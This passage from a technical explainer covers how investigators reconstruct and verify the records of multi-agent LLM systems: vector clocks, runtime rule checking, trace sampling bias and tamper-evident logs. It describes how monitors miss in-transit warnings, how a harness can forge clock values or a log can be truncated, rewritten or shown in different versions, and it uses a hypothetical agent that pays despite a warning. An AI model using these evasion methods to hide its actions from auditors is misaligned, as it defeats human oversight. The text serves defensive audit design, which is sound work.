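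Schwarz and Mattern describe two ways to shorten the vectors sent with messages. A process can send each recipient only the entries that have changed since its last message to that recipient. This requires messages to arrive in the order they were sent, and the recipient can no longer tell from the shortened vectors alone whether one message depended on another. Alternatively, each message can carry only the sender's own event count, which the recipient logs. Software can then rebuild the full vectors after the run by following these references backwards.

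The second method suits investigations because many traces already contain the data it needs. If each process's events have a reliable sequence and each receipt is linked to the matching send, an investigator can compute vector clocks for a system that never used them. However, the vectors come too late to stop the payment.

### Checking rules while agents work

*Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses vector clocks during the run to decide what an agent may do next. The logic lets a programmer write rules about the events that an agent could have information on when it makes a decision. Bollig built the logic into ZipperGen, a framework in which each decision in a workflow belongs to one agent.

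The paper's main example is a team of coding agents. A TestRunner tests a patch, a Security agent scans it, and a Committer decides whether to merge it. The Committer may merge only if the tests have passed with no later failure that it could know of, the scan has cleared the patch with no later critical issue that it could know of, and both results concern the version it is about to merge. The part about tests is written

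@TestRunner((*status* ≠ failed ∧ *status* ≠ pending) **S** *status* = passed).

The symbol **S** stands for "since". Here it means that the status was "passed" at some point and has not been "failed" or "pending" since. The prefix @TestRunner makes the software check this in the TestRunner's history, up to the latest TestRunner event that the Committer could know of.

Every message carries the sender's vector clock and a table of results and values for each agent's latest known event. The receiver copies an agent's row only if the sender's count for that agent is higher than its own, so a message that arrives out of order can't overwrite newer information.

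Suppose the TestRunner then finds a failure and reports it, but the report is still in transit when the Committer decides. Bollig's rule allows the merge. That is fair to the Committer, which had not received the report, but it also lets a broken patch through. A monitor that sorted all events by sending time would place the failure report before the merge decision, and would either block the merge or later flag the Committer for ignoring the report.

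The wording of a rule can reduce that risk. In the payment case, the warning never reached X, so a rule that X may pay unless R's latest known status is "warned" would have allowed the payment. A rule that X may pay only if R's latest known status is "verified" would have blocked it. The logic treats a simple condition about an agent as false if nothing from that agent has arrived, so missing messages block the action when the rule requires a clearance but not when it only checks for an objection.

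Bollig proved that the software's answer always matches the formal meaning of the rule and checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean. With four agents, the merge rule took at most 0.072 ms per event and added 1.2 kilobytes to each message. In a separate scaling test, the added data grew from 1.1 kilobytes with 2 agents to 17 kilobytes with 32. The timings exclude encoding and sending the messages, but they are far shorter than a model call.

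Writing the rules correctly may be harder than running them. Bollig asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex to build two small workflows from short descriptions, three times each. All six eventually worked, but in one run Codex first put the "since" condition in the wrong place, so that it checked the deciding agent's history rather than the reporting agent's. Codex's own tests exposed the mistake.

### Influence that leaves no message

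Vector clocks are designed for processes that communicate only by messages, but agents often share files, memory stores and caches as well. Suppose R also marks the supplier as unverified in a shared file at 1,016 ms, and X reads the file at 1,018 ms but pays anyway. If nobody records the write and the read, the vectors still show the warning and the payment as concurrent. Someone relying on them would wrongly conclude that X had not seen the warning before it paid.

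The remedy is to treat the file as another process. A write then counts as a message to the file and a read as a message from it, so X would pick up R's count of 2 when it read the file, and the payment would be ordered after the warning. A single counter for a whole store would add false dependencies, since reading one supplier's record would make X seem to depend on every earlier write to any record. *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2024) avoids this in a data store by giving each database key its own entry. In a trace, the harness can get much the same result by logging which version of a record each read returned.

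Logging only when each read and write started and finished gives a weaker result. Rodríguez, Castañeda and Piña (2026), in *On the Limits of Causal Observation in Shared-Memory Systems*, prove that no monitor observing operations from outside can report every case in which one operation finished before another began without also reporting false ones.

A log entry and the event it describes are separate steps, with a gap between them. Suppose R's write finishes just before X's read starts in one run, and just after X's read starts in another. If both moments fall in the gaps between log entries, the two runs produce identical logs. The monitor must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong about one of them. This holds even if the log orders its own entries perfectly.

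Where the monitor writes its entries determines which kind of mistake it makes:

- With entries outside the operation, one before it starts and one after it ends, every "R's write finished before X's read started" is true, but the monitor may miss some cases.
- With entries inside the operation, after it starts and before it ends, the monitor catches every case but may report false ones.
- With both entries before the moments they describe, or both after, it can make either mistake.

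A harness that logs a tool call just before making it and again when the result comes back places both entries outside the call. This is better for an investigation because the log won't falsely put R's write before X's read. The gaps between the entries and the call are usually short on ordinary machines, so most operations whose order remains in doubt will have run close together.

Even a correct answer would give only the order of the operations in time, not whether information passed between them. R's write can finish before X reads a different record, in which case X learns nothing from the write. Information can also pass between two operations that overlap. Rodríguez and colleagues show that neither temporal order nor information flow implies the other. A record of the version X read is therefore better evidence of information flow than any pair of start and end times.

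Recorded messages can also make influence look more likely than it was. The entries in the payment's vector add up to five, for the payment itself and four earlier events that could have influenced it, so the vector rules out the other three of the example's eight events. In a long run it rules out much less, because everything that happens before a message is sent also happens before it is received. After a few rounds of conversation, nearly every early event happens before nearly every late one. The vector clock would still count a received message even if the harness cut it from the model's input to save space.

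### False counters

So far, every process has recorded its counts accurately. Suppose that P forwards the warning, X receives it, and X pays anyway. The payment's true vector is (4,2,3,0). Whoever controls X's harness could record (2,1,3,0) instead, which would make the warning and the payment look concurrent.

Signatures on the entries don't prevent this. They stop X from making up counts for P and R, but (2,1) is a genuine pair of older counts that X received with P's instruction. Sun and colleagues describe this trick of picking old values from received clocks and propose a system, Chrono, to stop it. Each Chrono clock comes with a proof that the process produced it by a permitted update from earlier clocks that also have valid proofs.

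There are three ways to produce the proofs. The first uses a group of validators that check each update and sign the result. If at most *f* validators are dishonest, *f* + 1 matching signatures are enough, because at least one comes from an honest validator. The second uses a single machine that does the checking inside protected hardware, so users have to trust its manufacturer or cloud provider. The third uses cryptographic proofs that need no outside validator, but each took more than a second in Sun and colleagues' tests, compared with milliseconds for the other methods. In a test where one process repeatedly requested a shared lock, validators added less than 1% to the delay and protected hardware added 38%.

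X can also return to the clock it had before the warning arrived, (2,1,1,0), and continue from there. Each step would still follow the update rules. To block this, Chrono's design has validators store the highest count they have approved for each process and refuse to approve a second branch. Each approval then needs at least (*N* + *f* + 1)/2 signatures, so that any two approvals share an honest validator. With ten validators, three of them dishonest, the number needed rises from four to seven. Sun and colleagues left this check for future work, so the version they tested doesn't include it.

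Neither check can make X record the warning in its clock. The paper's worked example assumes that a dishonest process merges the clock of the message it received, but Chrono's rules also allow a process to update its clock without an incoming one, as it would for a local event. If X's harness reads the warning but never merges the warning's clock, the payment gets the vector (2,1,2,0) and a valid proof, as if the warning had never arrived. Evidence that X received the warning would have to come from another source, such as a receipt that X signed or a later message from X that contains the warning's hash.

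## What do sampling and filtering do to the causal picture?

Records also go missing without any dishonesty. Storing every trace of a busy system is expensive, so companies keep some and discard the rest, a practice called sampling. *Trace Sampling 2.0* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Alibaba's shopping platform produces about 20 million gigabytes of trace data a day. Other records disappear because of overload, privacy rules or gaps in the software.

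### How records disappear

In head sampling, the software decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. It usually does this with a calculation on the trace identifier that keeps a fixed share of traces, such as 5%. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* points out that this method can't guarantee that traces with errors will be kept, because the software decides before any error has happened.

Tail sampling postpones the choice to keep or drop a trace until all or most of its spans have arrived. The harnesses send their spans to a collector, a program that gathers spans and forwards them to storage. The collector then applies rules such as "keep every trace with an error" or "keep every trace longer than five seconds". The component described in OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* (2026) waits 30 seconds by default before applying its rules.

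That is long enough for most web requests, but agents may work for minutes. Suppose X's payment tool fails two minutes into a run. The collector may already have discarded the trace as uneventful, in which case it discards the span with the error too. If the collector no longer has a record of the trace, it treats the late span as the start of a new trace and makes a new sampling decision. It may then keep the error but none of the steps that led to it.

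The same component holds 50,000 traces in memory by default. When it runs out of room, it removes the oldest trace, even if that trace is still awaiting a decision on whether to keep it. Huye (2026) explains in *Characterizing Microservices and Accommodating Tracing Observability Loss* that buffers on the machines that produce the spans can fill up too. These losses probably aren't random, because a system under strain is more likely both to lose records and to behave unusually.

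A stored trace may later be deleted. If the company deletes traces after 30 days and the supplier complains after 60, there is nothing left to examine. An AI agent may help decide what to delete. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (Siddharth, Garai and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM system with an agent that recommends rules for pruning traces and applies them after asking the user. In tests, the agent chose the best sampling method in 5 of the 9 cases where it applied a rule.

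Some records are never created. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) notes that most diagnosis methods that use traces assume every service records spans, which a closed-source payment tool may not do. The agents in the IBM system do record their calls, but each writes its own log and they don't pass trace context to each other, so anyone following a request between agents has to join the logs afterwards.

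### The payment without P

Suppose the collector drops P's spans and keeps everything else. Even with perfect clocks, the investigator now sees only this:

| Event | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| R sends the account number | 1,000 |
| X receives an instruction | 1,013 |
| R sends a warning | 1,016 |
| X calls the payment tool | 1,020 |
| G records the call | 1,022 |

Nothing in the trace links R to X any more, and using the timestamps to fill the gap would be misleading. P instructed X, but X started work 13 ms after R sent the account number, so R seems to have instructed X directly. R then sent a warning that never reached X, but X paid 4 ms later, so X seems to have ignored it.

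Vector clocks would help here if X's harness kept them. The payment's vector, (2,1,2,0) for P, R, X and G, still counts two events at P, so P must have been involved. The 1 for R again shows that no recorded chain of messages carried the warning to X.

### Which gaps can a reader see?

X's span still contains the identifier of its parent, P's missing span. Checkly's *Missing Spans* calls a span disconnected in this way an orphan span. Other losses are harder to notice.

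| What is missing | Example | Visible gap? |
|---|---|---|
| A node that had children | P's span for the instruction to X | Yes, X's span is an orphan |
| A node without children | G's record of the call | No, the payment seems never to have reached G |
| An edge | The trace context in P's message to X | Usually not, X's work looks like a separate, complete trace |
| A field | The account number in X's call | Only if the software leaves a marker or the format requires the field |

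An orphan doesn't prove that a record was lost either. Splunk warns users of its trace viewer that the parent may still be on its way. Honeycomb's *Common questions when troubleshooting your trace data* describes another harmless case, in which an outside caller sends its own trace header. The receiving service then records a parent that belongs to the caller's system and will never arrive.

Huye measured how often records are missing from traces published by large companies. In an hour of Alibaba's data from 2021, 41% of about 1.6 million traces had at least one hole, meaning one or more consecutive missing records. The share was 9.7% in an hour of Alibaba's 2022 data and 5.7% in a dataset from Uber. Most holes in the Alibaba data were a single missing call. Nobody outside the companies knows why the records are missing.

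The Uber figure counts only traces with orphan spans, so it leaves out lost spans that had no children. Alibaba's format exposes more missing records because it numbers each call by its position in the call tree. Call 0.1.1.1 is inside call 0.1.1, so a trace that contains the first but not the second must have lost a record. Both sets of traces come from ordinary web services, and agent systems may lose more or fewer records.

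Missing fields are often deliberate, since companies have good reasons to remove account numbers and personal data. Seyedghorban and colleagues' tool can record a hash of a tool call's arguments, which lets an investigator check a suspected value without having the original text. However, a plain hash of an eight-digit account number hides very little, because a computer can quickly try all 100 million possibilities. Mixing a secret key into the hash prevents this, but then only people with the key can check a suspected value.

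### When the missing runs differ from the rest

Tail sampling can create a false pattern even if every trace it keeps is complete. Suppose the company has 10,000 runs, of which 10% have a tool error and, independently, 10% are slow. The collector keeps only runs with at least one of these problems.

| Type of run | All runs | Runs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Error and slow | 100 | 100 |
| Error, not slow | 900 | 900 |
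| Slow, no error | 900 | 900 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 1,900 |

Of the 1,000 kept runs with an error, 100 (10%) are slow. All 900 kept runs without an error are slow, because the collector discards fast runs that have no error. Errors therefore appear to prevent slowness. Statisticians call this Berkson's paradox. It is especially misleading here because an engineer could easily think of a plausible explanation, such as that a failed tool call ends early and saves time.

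The collector would also discard the payment run, even though the money went to the wrong account. X's call succeeded and took only milliseconds, so the run was neither slow nor faulty by these rules. *Gleaner* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) shows a similar case from ordinary web software. The trace had a success status and normal timing, so a sampler that checked only those would have discarded it, even though a log message inside it reported a serious configuration failure.

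### Measured effects on diagnosis

Yang and colleagues tested how sampling affects automatic diagnosis. They injected 161 faults into a train-booking application built for research, collected more than 1.4 million traces, and gave different selections of those traces to programs that try to find the cause of a fault. The table shows how often two of these programs ranked the true cause first.

| Traces supplied | Nezha | ShapleyIQ |
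|---|---|---|
| All traces | 11% | 41% |
| 1%, chosen only for being abnormal | 3% | 35% |
| 1%, chosen only for variety | 5% | 11% |
| 1%, balanced selection | 19% | 56% |

Both programs did worse with only the most abnormal traces than with all of them. ShapleyIQ compares normal runs with abnormal ones, so it needs normal runs of each kind of request. The balanced selection gave better results than the full data, which the team attributes to removing repetitive traces that added little. A third program's results hardly changed because it relied mainly on summary statistics that the team supplied separately.

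Discarding data therefore doesn't always harm diagnosis. These programs look for faults that affect many requests, so one trace can stand in for another. But someone investigating a single payment needs that payment's trace.

Sampling often discards healthy traces first. Wu and colleagues report that several tail samplers keep less than 1% of normal traces, and they cite earlier research in which up to 27.17% of engineers' searches for a trace found nothing. Their method keeps part of every trace and drops individual spans, using the program's source code to work out which spans can be inferred from others. Averaged over four diagnosis programs, the top-ranked answer was correct about 61% of the time with this method, compared with 27% when the researchers chose spans without using the code. One reason for the difference is that different requests, such as buying a comfort-class seat and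 buying an economy one, can look identical once the spans that distinguish them are gone.

Reconstruction of this kind will probably work less well for agents, because a language model decides an agent's next step during the run, whereas source code may guarantee that one function always calls another. Even ordinary services can be hard to predict. Huye considered filling gaps in traces with the calls that a service usually makes, but found that about 40% of the calling services in Alibaba's 2021 data, which made about 60% of all calls, varied their calls in ways the traces couldn't explain. Any reconstructed span is an inference, and a trace used as evidence should label it as one.

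In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that for agents too, a fault-free run of the same task made some injected faults easier to identify, though it did not help identify a bypassed safety check.

### Remedies and their limits

If the harnesses of R, P and X each keep 10% of their spans at random, all three sets survive in only 1 run in 1,000. When R's and X's spans do survive together, P's are missing nine times out of ten. Consistent sampling avoids this by giving every harness the same random number *r*, usually the last 56 bits of the trace identifier. As OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* sets out, a harness with sampling probability *p* keeps its spans if

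*r* ≥ (1 − *p*) × 2⁵⁶.

With *p* = 10% everywhere, all three harnesses keep the same runs, so 1 run in 10 has a complete trace and the others have none. If the harnesses use different rates, the lowest one limits how many traces are complete. In an OpenTelemetry example, one service keeps every trace, another keeps 1 in 10 and a third keeps 1 in 1,000, so only 1 in 1,000 is complete. If R and X kept everything and P kept 10%, then 90% of traces would lack P, as in the example above. Companies can avoid this by having every agent follow the sampling decision made at the root of the trace.

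The software can also record the sampling probability in each span. A span kept with probability *p* then counts as 1/*p* spans, which OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* calls its adjusted count. Weighting spans this way can remove the false pattern in the 10,000 runs. Suppose the collector also keeps a random 5% of the 8,100 runs with neither problem, about 405 runs, and counts each as 20. The runs without an error then total 900 + 405 × 20 = 9,000, of which 900 are slow. That is 10%, the same as for runs with an error.

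Weighting can't correct for a group of runs if the collector keeps none of them. It also requires knowing the probability that a run was kept, and OpenTelemetry requires software that doesn't know this probability to erase the recorded value. Even correct weights recover only totals, so an investigator could estimate that about 20 runs resembled a recorded one but couldn't learn what happened in the other 19.

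Sequence numbers help reveal gaps within a run. If P's harness numbers its records and the trace contains 1 and 3, record 2 is missing. But losing the last record leaves no gap. In the payment case, P's last event was receiving the warning, and P sent nothing afterwards, so X's vector shows only that P had at least two events. The missing third event is the one that shows P had the warning before X paid. The harness can make such a loss detectable by writing a final record with the total count, unless it crashes first.

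Huye proposes carrying a short summary of the earlier steps along with each request. The summary is lost only if the request fails, so it can remain available even when the collector drops a span. Software could then put X's span back below P's, though it couldn't recover what P wrote. So far, Huye has measured the method's overhead but not how accurately it rebuilds traces.

A gap in the numbers doesn't show why records are missing, so the software should also leave a marker that gives the reason, such as "removed for privacy" or "dropped under load". Existing tools do part of this. Meta's tracing system marks call paths that were cut short. OpenTelemetry's tail sampler counts the traces it evicts before deciding whether to keep them, though the count doesn't identify which traces they were. Operators can also make the sampler label each kept span with the rule that selected it. From those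 labels, an engineer could tell that the 1,900 runs are not a fair sample.

For many agent systems, the simplest remedy is not to sample. OpenTelemetry advises against sampling when a system produces no more than tens of small traces per second, or when regulation forbids discarding data. MLflow's *Sampling Strategies for Distributed Systems Observability* recommends keeping all traces of language model and agent calls. Few companies pay suppliers so often that keeping every trace would be too expensive. Even if they kept every trace, they would still have to deal with overload, missing context and tools that record nothing.

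### Choosing which traces to disclose

An operator who picks traces after an incident can leave out those that make someone look bad, while a sampling rule set in advance selects traces without regard to this. Suppose X paid despite receiving a warning in 10 of 10,000 runs. A random 10% sample has a 35% chance of containing none of the ten, so their absence is only weak evidence that X never ignored a warning. An operator who selects traces by hand can exclude all ten, and every remaining trace will still be genuine and complete.

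Consistent sampling lets anyone who knows the rule calculate from a trace identifier whether the company should have kept that trace. If X passed its identifiers to G and G logged them, an auditor can list the traces that should exist and ask for them. Without an outside list of identifiers, the auditor can only compare totals. A 10% sample of 10,000 runs should contain about 1,000 traces, with a standard deviation of 30, so neither the total nor signatures would reveal that ten had been removed.

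## How does tamper-evident logging work, and what does it prove?

An operator who holds a trace can alter it as well as withhold parts of it. Suppose someone at the company changes the account number in P's instruction after the money goes missing, so that X appears to have paid an account P never mentioned. Tamper-evident logging can't prevent this, but it can let other people detect it. Whether they do depends mostly on what they held before the change.

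### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. The table shows a chain for three events from the payment case. Its four-character hashes are invented, and a real SHA-256 hash has 64 hexadecimal characters. The last column isn't part of the log, because anyone can compute it.

| Entry | Content | Stored hash of the previous entry | Hash of this entry |
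|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R sends P account number 30517724 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | P instructs X to pay 30517724 | 7c1e | b093 |
| 3 | X pays 30517724 | b093 | 52fa |

To check the chain, a reader hashes each entry and compares the result with the value stored in the next one. If somebody changes the account number in entry 2 to 30517789, the hash of entry 2 changes too, say to e6d8. Entry 3 still contains the old hash, b093, so the check fails between entries 2 and 3. The reader learns that something has changed there, but not what the original entry contained.

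The editor can remove the mismatch by replacing b093 in entry 3 with e6d8. There is no entry 4 holding a hash of the old entry 3, so the whole chain now passes. In a longer log the editor would have to recompute every later hash, but a computer can do a million in seconds. SHA-256 uses no secret, so anyone who can write to the file can do this.

Deleting entries from the end of the log is even easier. If somebody deletes entry 3, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain, and the log no longer shows a payment. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) explains that a reader can't detect this from the log alone because every prefix of a valid chain is also valid. A final record with the total number of entries doesn't help against somebody who can recompute the chain, because they can write a new final record.

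BioFirewall screens genome-editing plans made by AI agents and keeps a hash-chained log of its decisions. The same administrators control the log and the program that verifies it. Ali and colleagues therefore say the chain protects against accidental corruption and people without special access, but not against the administrators. Their remedy is to keep the latest hash and the number of entries somewhere else. In the example, anyone who had noted "3 entries, 52fa" would catch both the edit and the deletion.

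Tests can make hash chains look stronger than they are. For *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) built a logging system for AI agents and tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. With the chain alone, they detected every reordering and nine of the ten edits and deletions, missing only changes to the last entry. The 90% rate reflects their choice of positions, since an edit to a randomly chosen entry would go undetected only once in 10,000 times. But the edits evidently left the later hashes unchanged, and an attacker who recomputed those hashes would have escaped detection every time.

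### Keys that change

A message authentication code (MAC) is a keyed hash that only someone with the key can produce or check. If the harness adds a MAC to each entry, a person who can write to the file but lacks the key can't recompute the chain. However, the harness needs the key to write new entries, so an intruder who takes over its machine also gets the key.

Forward-secure logging limits the damage by regularly changing the key and destroying the old one. The cryptographers Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee set out the goal in 1997. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gave a design that many later systems built on, with a journal version called *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). Leaving out the encryption that keeps the entries secret, it works like this:

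1. Before the first entry, the harness shares a secret key, *A*₁, with a trusted machine elsewhere.
2. For entry *j*, the harness hashes the entry together with the previous chain value to get a new chain value. It then computes a MAC of the new value with the current key, *A*ⱼ.
3. It computes the next key, *A*ⱼ₊₁ = H(*A*ⱼ), and erases *A*ⱼ.

The trusted machine still has *A*₁, so it can compute every later key and check every MAC. An intruder who breaks in after entry 3 finds only *A*₄. Recovering *A*₃ would mean reversing the hash function, which is infeasible. The intruder therefore can't make valid MACs for altered versions of entries 1 to 3.

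After the break-in, the intruder controls what the harness writes and can give every new entry a valid MAC. Schneier and Kelsey regard this as the main limit of their method. A careful intruder could leave the old entries alone and never log the break-in, so a log that passes verification doesn't show that the machine was safe when it wrote the entries. The intruder could also log a fake attack hours after the real one.

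The intruder can also delete the newest entries. Ma and Tsudik point out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that the trusted machine won't detect this unless it knows how many entries to expect. If the intruder deletes entry 3, the MACs on entries 1 and 2 are still valid. The intruder can't then continue the log from entry 2, because the next MAC would need *A*₃. The log would look as if the harness had stopped writing, which should raise suspicion if X keeps making payments. But if the intruder also shuts the machine down, a crash would explain the log equally well. Schneier and Kelsey's harness ends a finished log with a closing entry and destroys the last key, so a later intruder can't shorten that log and close it again.

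Checking only a log's latest MAC can miss changes to earlier entries. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, an outside reader can check the chain and ask the trusted machine to verify only the latest MAC, because that MAC is supposed to cover everything before it. Ma and Tsudik describe how an intruder can exploit this. Suppose the intruder alters entry 2, recomputes the chain values, and adds an entry 4 with a valid MAC under *A*₄. The latest MAC is correct, so the reader accepts the log. The MACs on entries 2 and 3 are wrong, but nobody finds out until the trusted machine checks each one.

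Ma and Tsudik's solution combines all the MACs into a single value and erases the individual ones. The intruder can't remove entry 3's contribution from the combined value, so truncation also fails. However, a reader must check the whole log to verify one entry.

Flaws in the software that checks logs can defeat forward security. Dörre and Ottenhues's *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald* examines the logging program installed on almost all modern Linux systems. Its optional sealing feature uses a new key for each period, 15 minutes in the paper's example. An intruder who breaks in at 8:35 finds the key for 8:30 to 8:45 and can forge a message from 8:32, but should not be able to forge one from 8:16. The payment case lasts 22 ms, so an intruder who broke in later in the same period could rewrite all of it.

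Dörre and Ottenhues found three flaws that let an intruder do much more. The checking program didn't make sure that old entries had been sealed with old keys, so an intruder could invent entries for any past time and seal them with a recent key. It also didn't detect missing periods, so an intruder could truncate the log. The third flaw let an intruder hide chosen entries from people who viewed the log through filters. All three dated from 2012, and the developers have merged fixes for the first two.

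Forward security protects an honest operator's records from a later intruder, but it gives an outsider little protection from the operator. The company could secretly keep a copy of *A*₁ and rewrite the log whenever it liked. In a dispute over the payment, the company may have the strongest reason to do so.

### Proofs from a log that nobody trusts

Crosby and Wallach's *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009) assumes that the operator may be dishonest from the beginning. Auditors keep short fingerprints of the log and regularly ask the operator to prove that the log still matches them. A hash chain would allow this, but to check an entry, an auditor would need every entry between it and the latest fingerprint. A Merkle tree makes the proofs much shorter.

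Suppose the company's log has one entry for each of the eight events in the payment case, in order of true time. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until a single hash remains, called the root. Write *h*₃ for the hash of entry 3 and *h*₁₋₄ for the hash that covers entries 1 to 4. To prove that P's instruction is entry 3, the company gives the auditor the entry and three hashes: *h*₄, *h*₁₋₂ and *h*₅₋₈. The auditor then makes four calculations:

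1. Hash entry 3 to get *h*₃.
2. Hash *h*₃ and *h*₄ together to get *h*₃₋₄.
3. Hash *h*₁₋₂ and *h*₃₋₄ together to get *h*₁₋₄.
4. Hash *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₈ together to get the root.

If the result equals the root the auditor already holds, the entry is in the log and hasn't changed. The auditor doesn't need to see the other seven entries. If somebody has altered the account number, the result will be different.

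Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A million is slightly less than 2²⁰, so a log with a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes if each hash is 32 bytes. Crosby and Wallach's proofs can contain up to twice as many hashes because they also include the path to the newest entry. For a log of 80 million entries, their program returned a proof of about 3 kilobytes, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes.

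Every new entry changes the log's root, so an auditor with an old root needs to know that the new log contains everything in the old one, unchanged and in the same order. Crosby and Wallach call their structure a history tree because the operator can use it to reconstruct the root of any earlier version.

Suppose the auditor got the root *h*₁₋₄ when the log had four entries, just after X received P's instruction. The root of the eight-entry log is the hash of *h*₁₋₄ and *h*₅₋₈, so the company only needs to supply *h*₅₋₈. The auditor hashes the old root with *h*₅₋₈ and checks that the result matches the new root. If the company had altered P's instruction in the meantime, the two wouldn't match. Sizes that aren't powers of two need a few more hashes. Going from three entries to seven takes five.

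The same method detects truncation. If the company cuts the log back to six entries, it can't prove to anyone who holds the eight-entry root that the shorter log is current.

A history tree can also help an auditor check for omissions when an operator chooses which records to disclose. Crosby and Wallach let entries carry labels, such as "warning". Any hash that covers a labelled entry gets the label too, and the software includes the labels in what it hashes. When an auditor asks for every warning, the company can leave out a branch of the tree only if the hash at its top has no "warning" label. Entries 5 and 6 record R's warning, so the company can't leave out the branch under *h*₅₋₈.

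The labels can also be numbers. If each hash carries the largest payment below it, an auditor can request all payments over $10,000 and check that none is missing. A company can similarly delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. These checks are reliable only if the agents' software labeled the entries correctly when it submitted them.

### Checkpoints in other hands

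All of these proofs compare the log with a root the auditor already has. A checkpoint consists of a root, the number of entries and the operator's signature. It is useful as evidence once someone other than the operator holds it. Suppose X's harness sends a checkpoint to G with each payment. The company can't later change P's instruction without contradicting G's copy, and the signature makes it hard for the company to deny having issued the checkpoint.

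The company could still equivocate, which means showing different versions of the log to different people. It might show its auditor all eight entries but show its insurer a six-entry log that omits R's warning, so that nobody appears to the insurer to have known of a problem. Each version has a valid checkpoint and valid proofs, so neither the auditor nor the insurer will find anything wrong by checking only the version it was shown.

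The auditor and insurer can expose the company by comparing checkpoints. If two signed checkpoints give the same number of entries but different roots, they alone prove equivocation. Here the numbers differ, so the auditor and insurer would ask for proof that the eight-entry log extends the six-entry one. The company can't supply it, because the fifth entry is R's warning in one log and X's payment in the other.

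In Crosby and Wallach's design, auditors make that comparison. The design requires whoever submits an entry to pass the resulting checkpoint to auditors immediately, and it assumes that at least one auditor is honest. Auditors may check a random selection of checkpoints to save work, but this is better at catching repeated tampering than a single alteration. If an auditor checked 10% of checkpoints and each alteration showed up in only one of them, the auditor would have a 99.5% chance of catching an operator who made 50 alterations, but only a 10% chance of catching one who altered a single payment. Checkpoints for high-value payments are therefore worth checking every time.

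A public transparency log makes comparison easier because anyone can inspect it. The best-known example is Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates browsers use to check which cryptographic key belongs to which website. Website owners can check the log for certificates they never requested. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* describes how Trillian, a program for running such logs, uses a Merkle tree. A company using a public log for its agents would normally submit only hashes, to keep the contents private.

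The operator of a public log could still send different versions to different visitors. Independent parties called witnesses make this harder. Each witness signs a checkpoint only after verifying that it extends the last checkpoint that witness signed. If readers require signatures from seven of ten witnesses, and at most three are dishonest, any two sets of signers share an honest witness, as with Chrono's validators, so readers could never accept two conflicting versions.

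### What an outside timestamp bounds

A checkpoint commits the operator to what a log contained, but its timestamp comes from the operator's own clock. A time-stamping authority supplies an independent time. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001), known as RFC 3161, describes the usual method. The company sends the authority a hash, such as the root of its log, and the authority returns a signed token containing the hash, the time and a serial number. The authority never sees the log, and the standard forbids it to examine the hash except to check its length.

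Suppose a token covers X's payment entry and gives the time as 12:00:00, with an accuracy of one second. If the authority is trustworthy, the entry existed by 12:00:01, but the harness might have written it at any earlier time. The payment might have happened before the entry was written, or not at all. It might also have happened afterwards, because a harness can log a call just before making it.

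A timestamp therefore gives a latest possible time for the entry but no earliest one. To establish an earliest time, the entry must contain something nobody could have known before then, such as the authority's previous token. If the harness copies the noon token into its next entry and a token from 12:01 covers that entry, the harness wrote the entry between those times, within the accuracy of the tokens. This doesn't prove when the payment itself happened.

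Regular tokens make backdating harder. Suppose that a week after the payment, the company adds a backdated entry saying that R had verified the account beforehand. If the company obtained a token every minute on the day of the payment, those tokens cover a log without this entry and so contradict its date. If the company didn't obtain its first token until a week later, nothing contradicts the false date.

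Tokens are less useful for ordering events that are close together. The standard's default rule is the same as for uncertainty intervals, so two tokens accurate to one second can be ordered only if their times are more than two seconds apart. The whole payment case takes 22 ms. An authority can instead guarantee that its own tokens always sort in the order it issued them, but that order could still differ from the order of the events if R's harness took longer than X's to request a token.

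Timestamps don't prevent equivocation either. The company can obtain tokens for two versions of its log on the same day and later present the more convenient one. The tokens don't identify who requested them, so neither token reveals that the other exists.

### Anchoring on a blockchain

Anchoring means putting a checkpoint on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together so that no single company can easily rewrite it. Bindschaedler and colleagues group agents' records into batches, build a Merkle tree for each batch, and hash its root together with the value from the previous batch. They publish only the 32-byte result and a link to the previous anchor on the blockchain, so the records' contents stay private. If the company loses or destroys its own copy of the log, the anchor shows that some log existed but not what it contained.

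The company can freely rewrite any entry it hasn't yet anchored, so anchoring more often leaves less room to tamper. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured the computing work on a test network and estimated the fees at assumed prices. Anchoring 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $2.30 on a low-cost network linked to Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one entry per second, batches of 100 leave up to 100 seconds of entries open to change. Batches of ten would reduce that to ten seconds and raise the cost on the low-cost network to about $23.

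They also tested equivocation by recording a second version of the log from each of ten starting points. Comparing the second version with the anchored roots of the first exposed the equivocation all ten times, but checking each version by itself never did. The comparison was bound to work because different logs have different roots, so the result is little evidence of how often a real company would get caught. That depends on whether somebody compares the company's log with the right anchors.

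The right anchors can be hard to find because a company could anchor one version of its log under one blockchain identity and another version under a second. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore require each recorder to announce its blockchain identity separately, for instance in a signed document. If the same identity anchors two versions of the same batch, the earlier version counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

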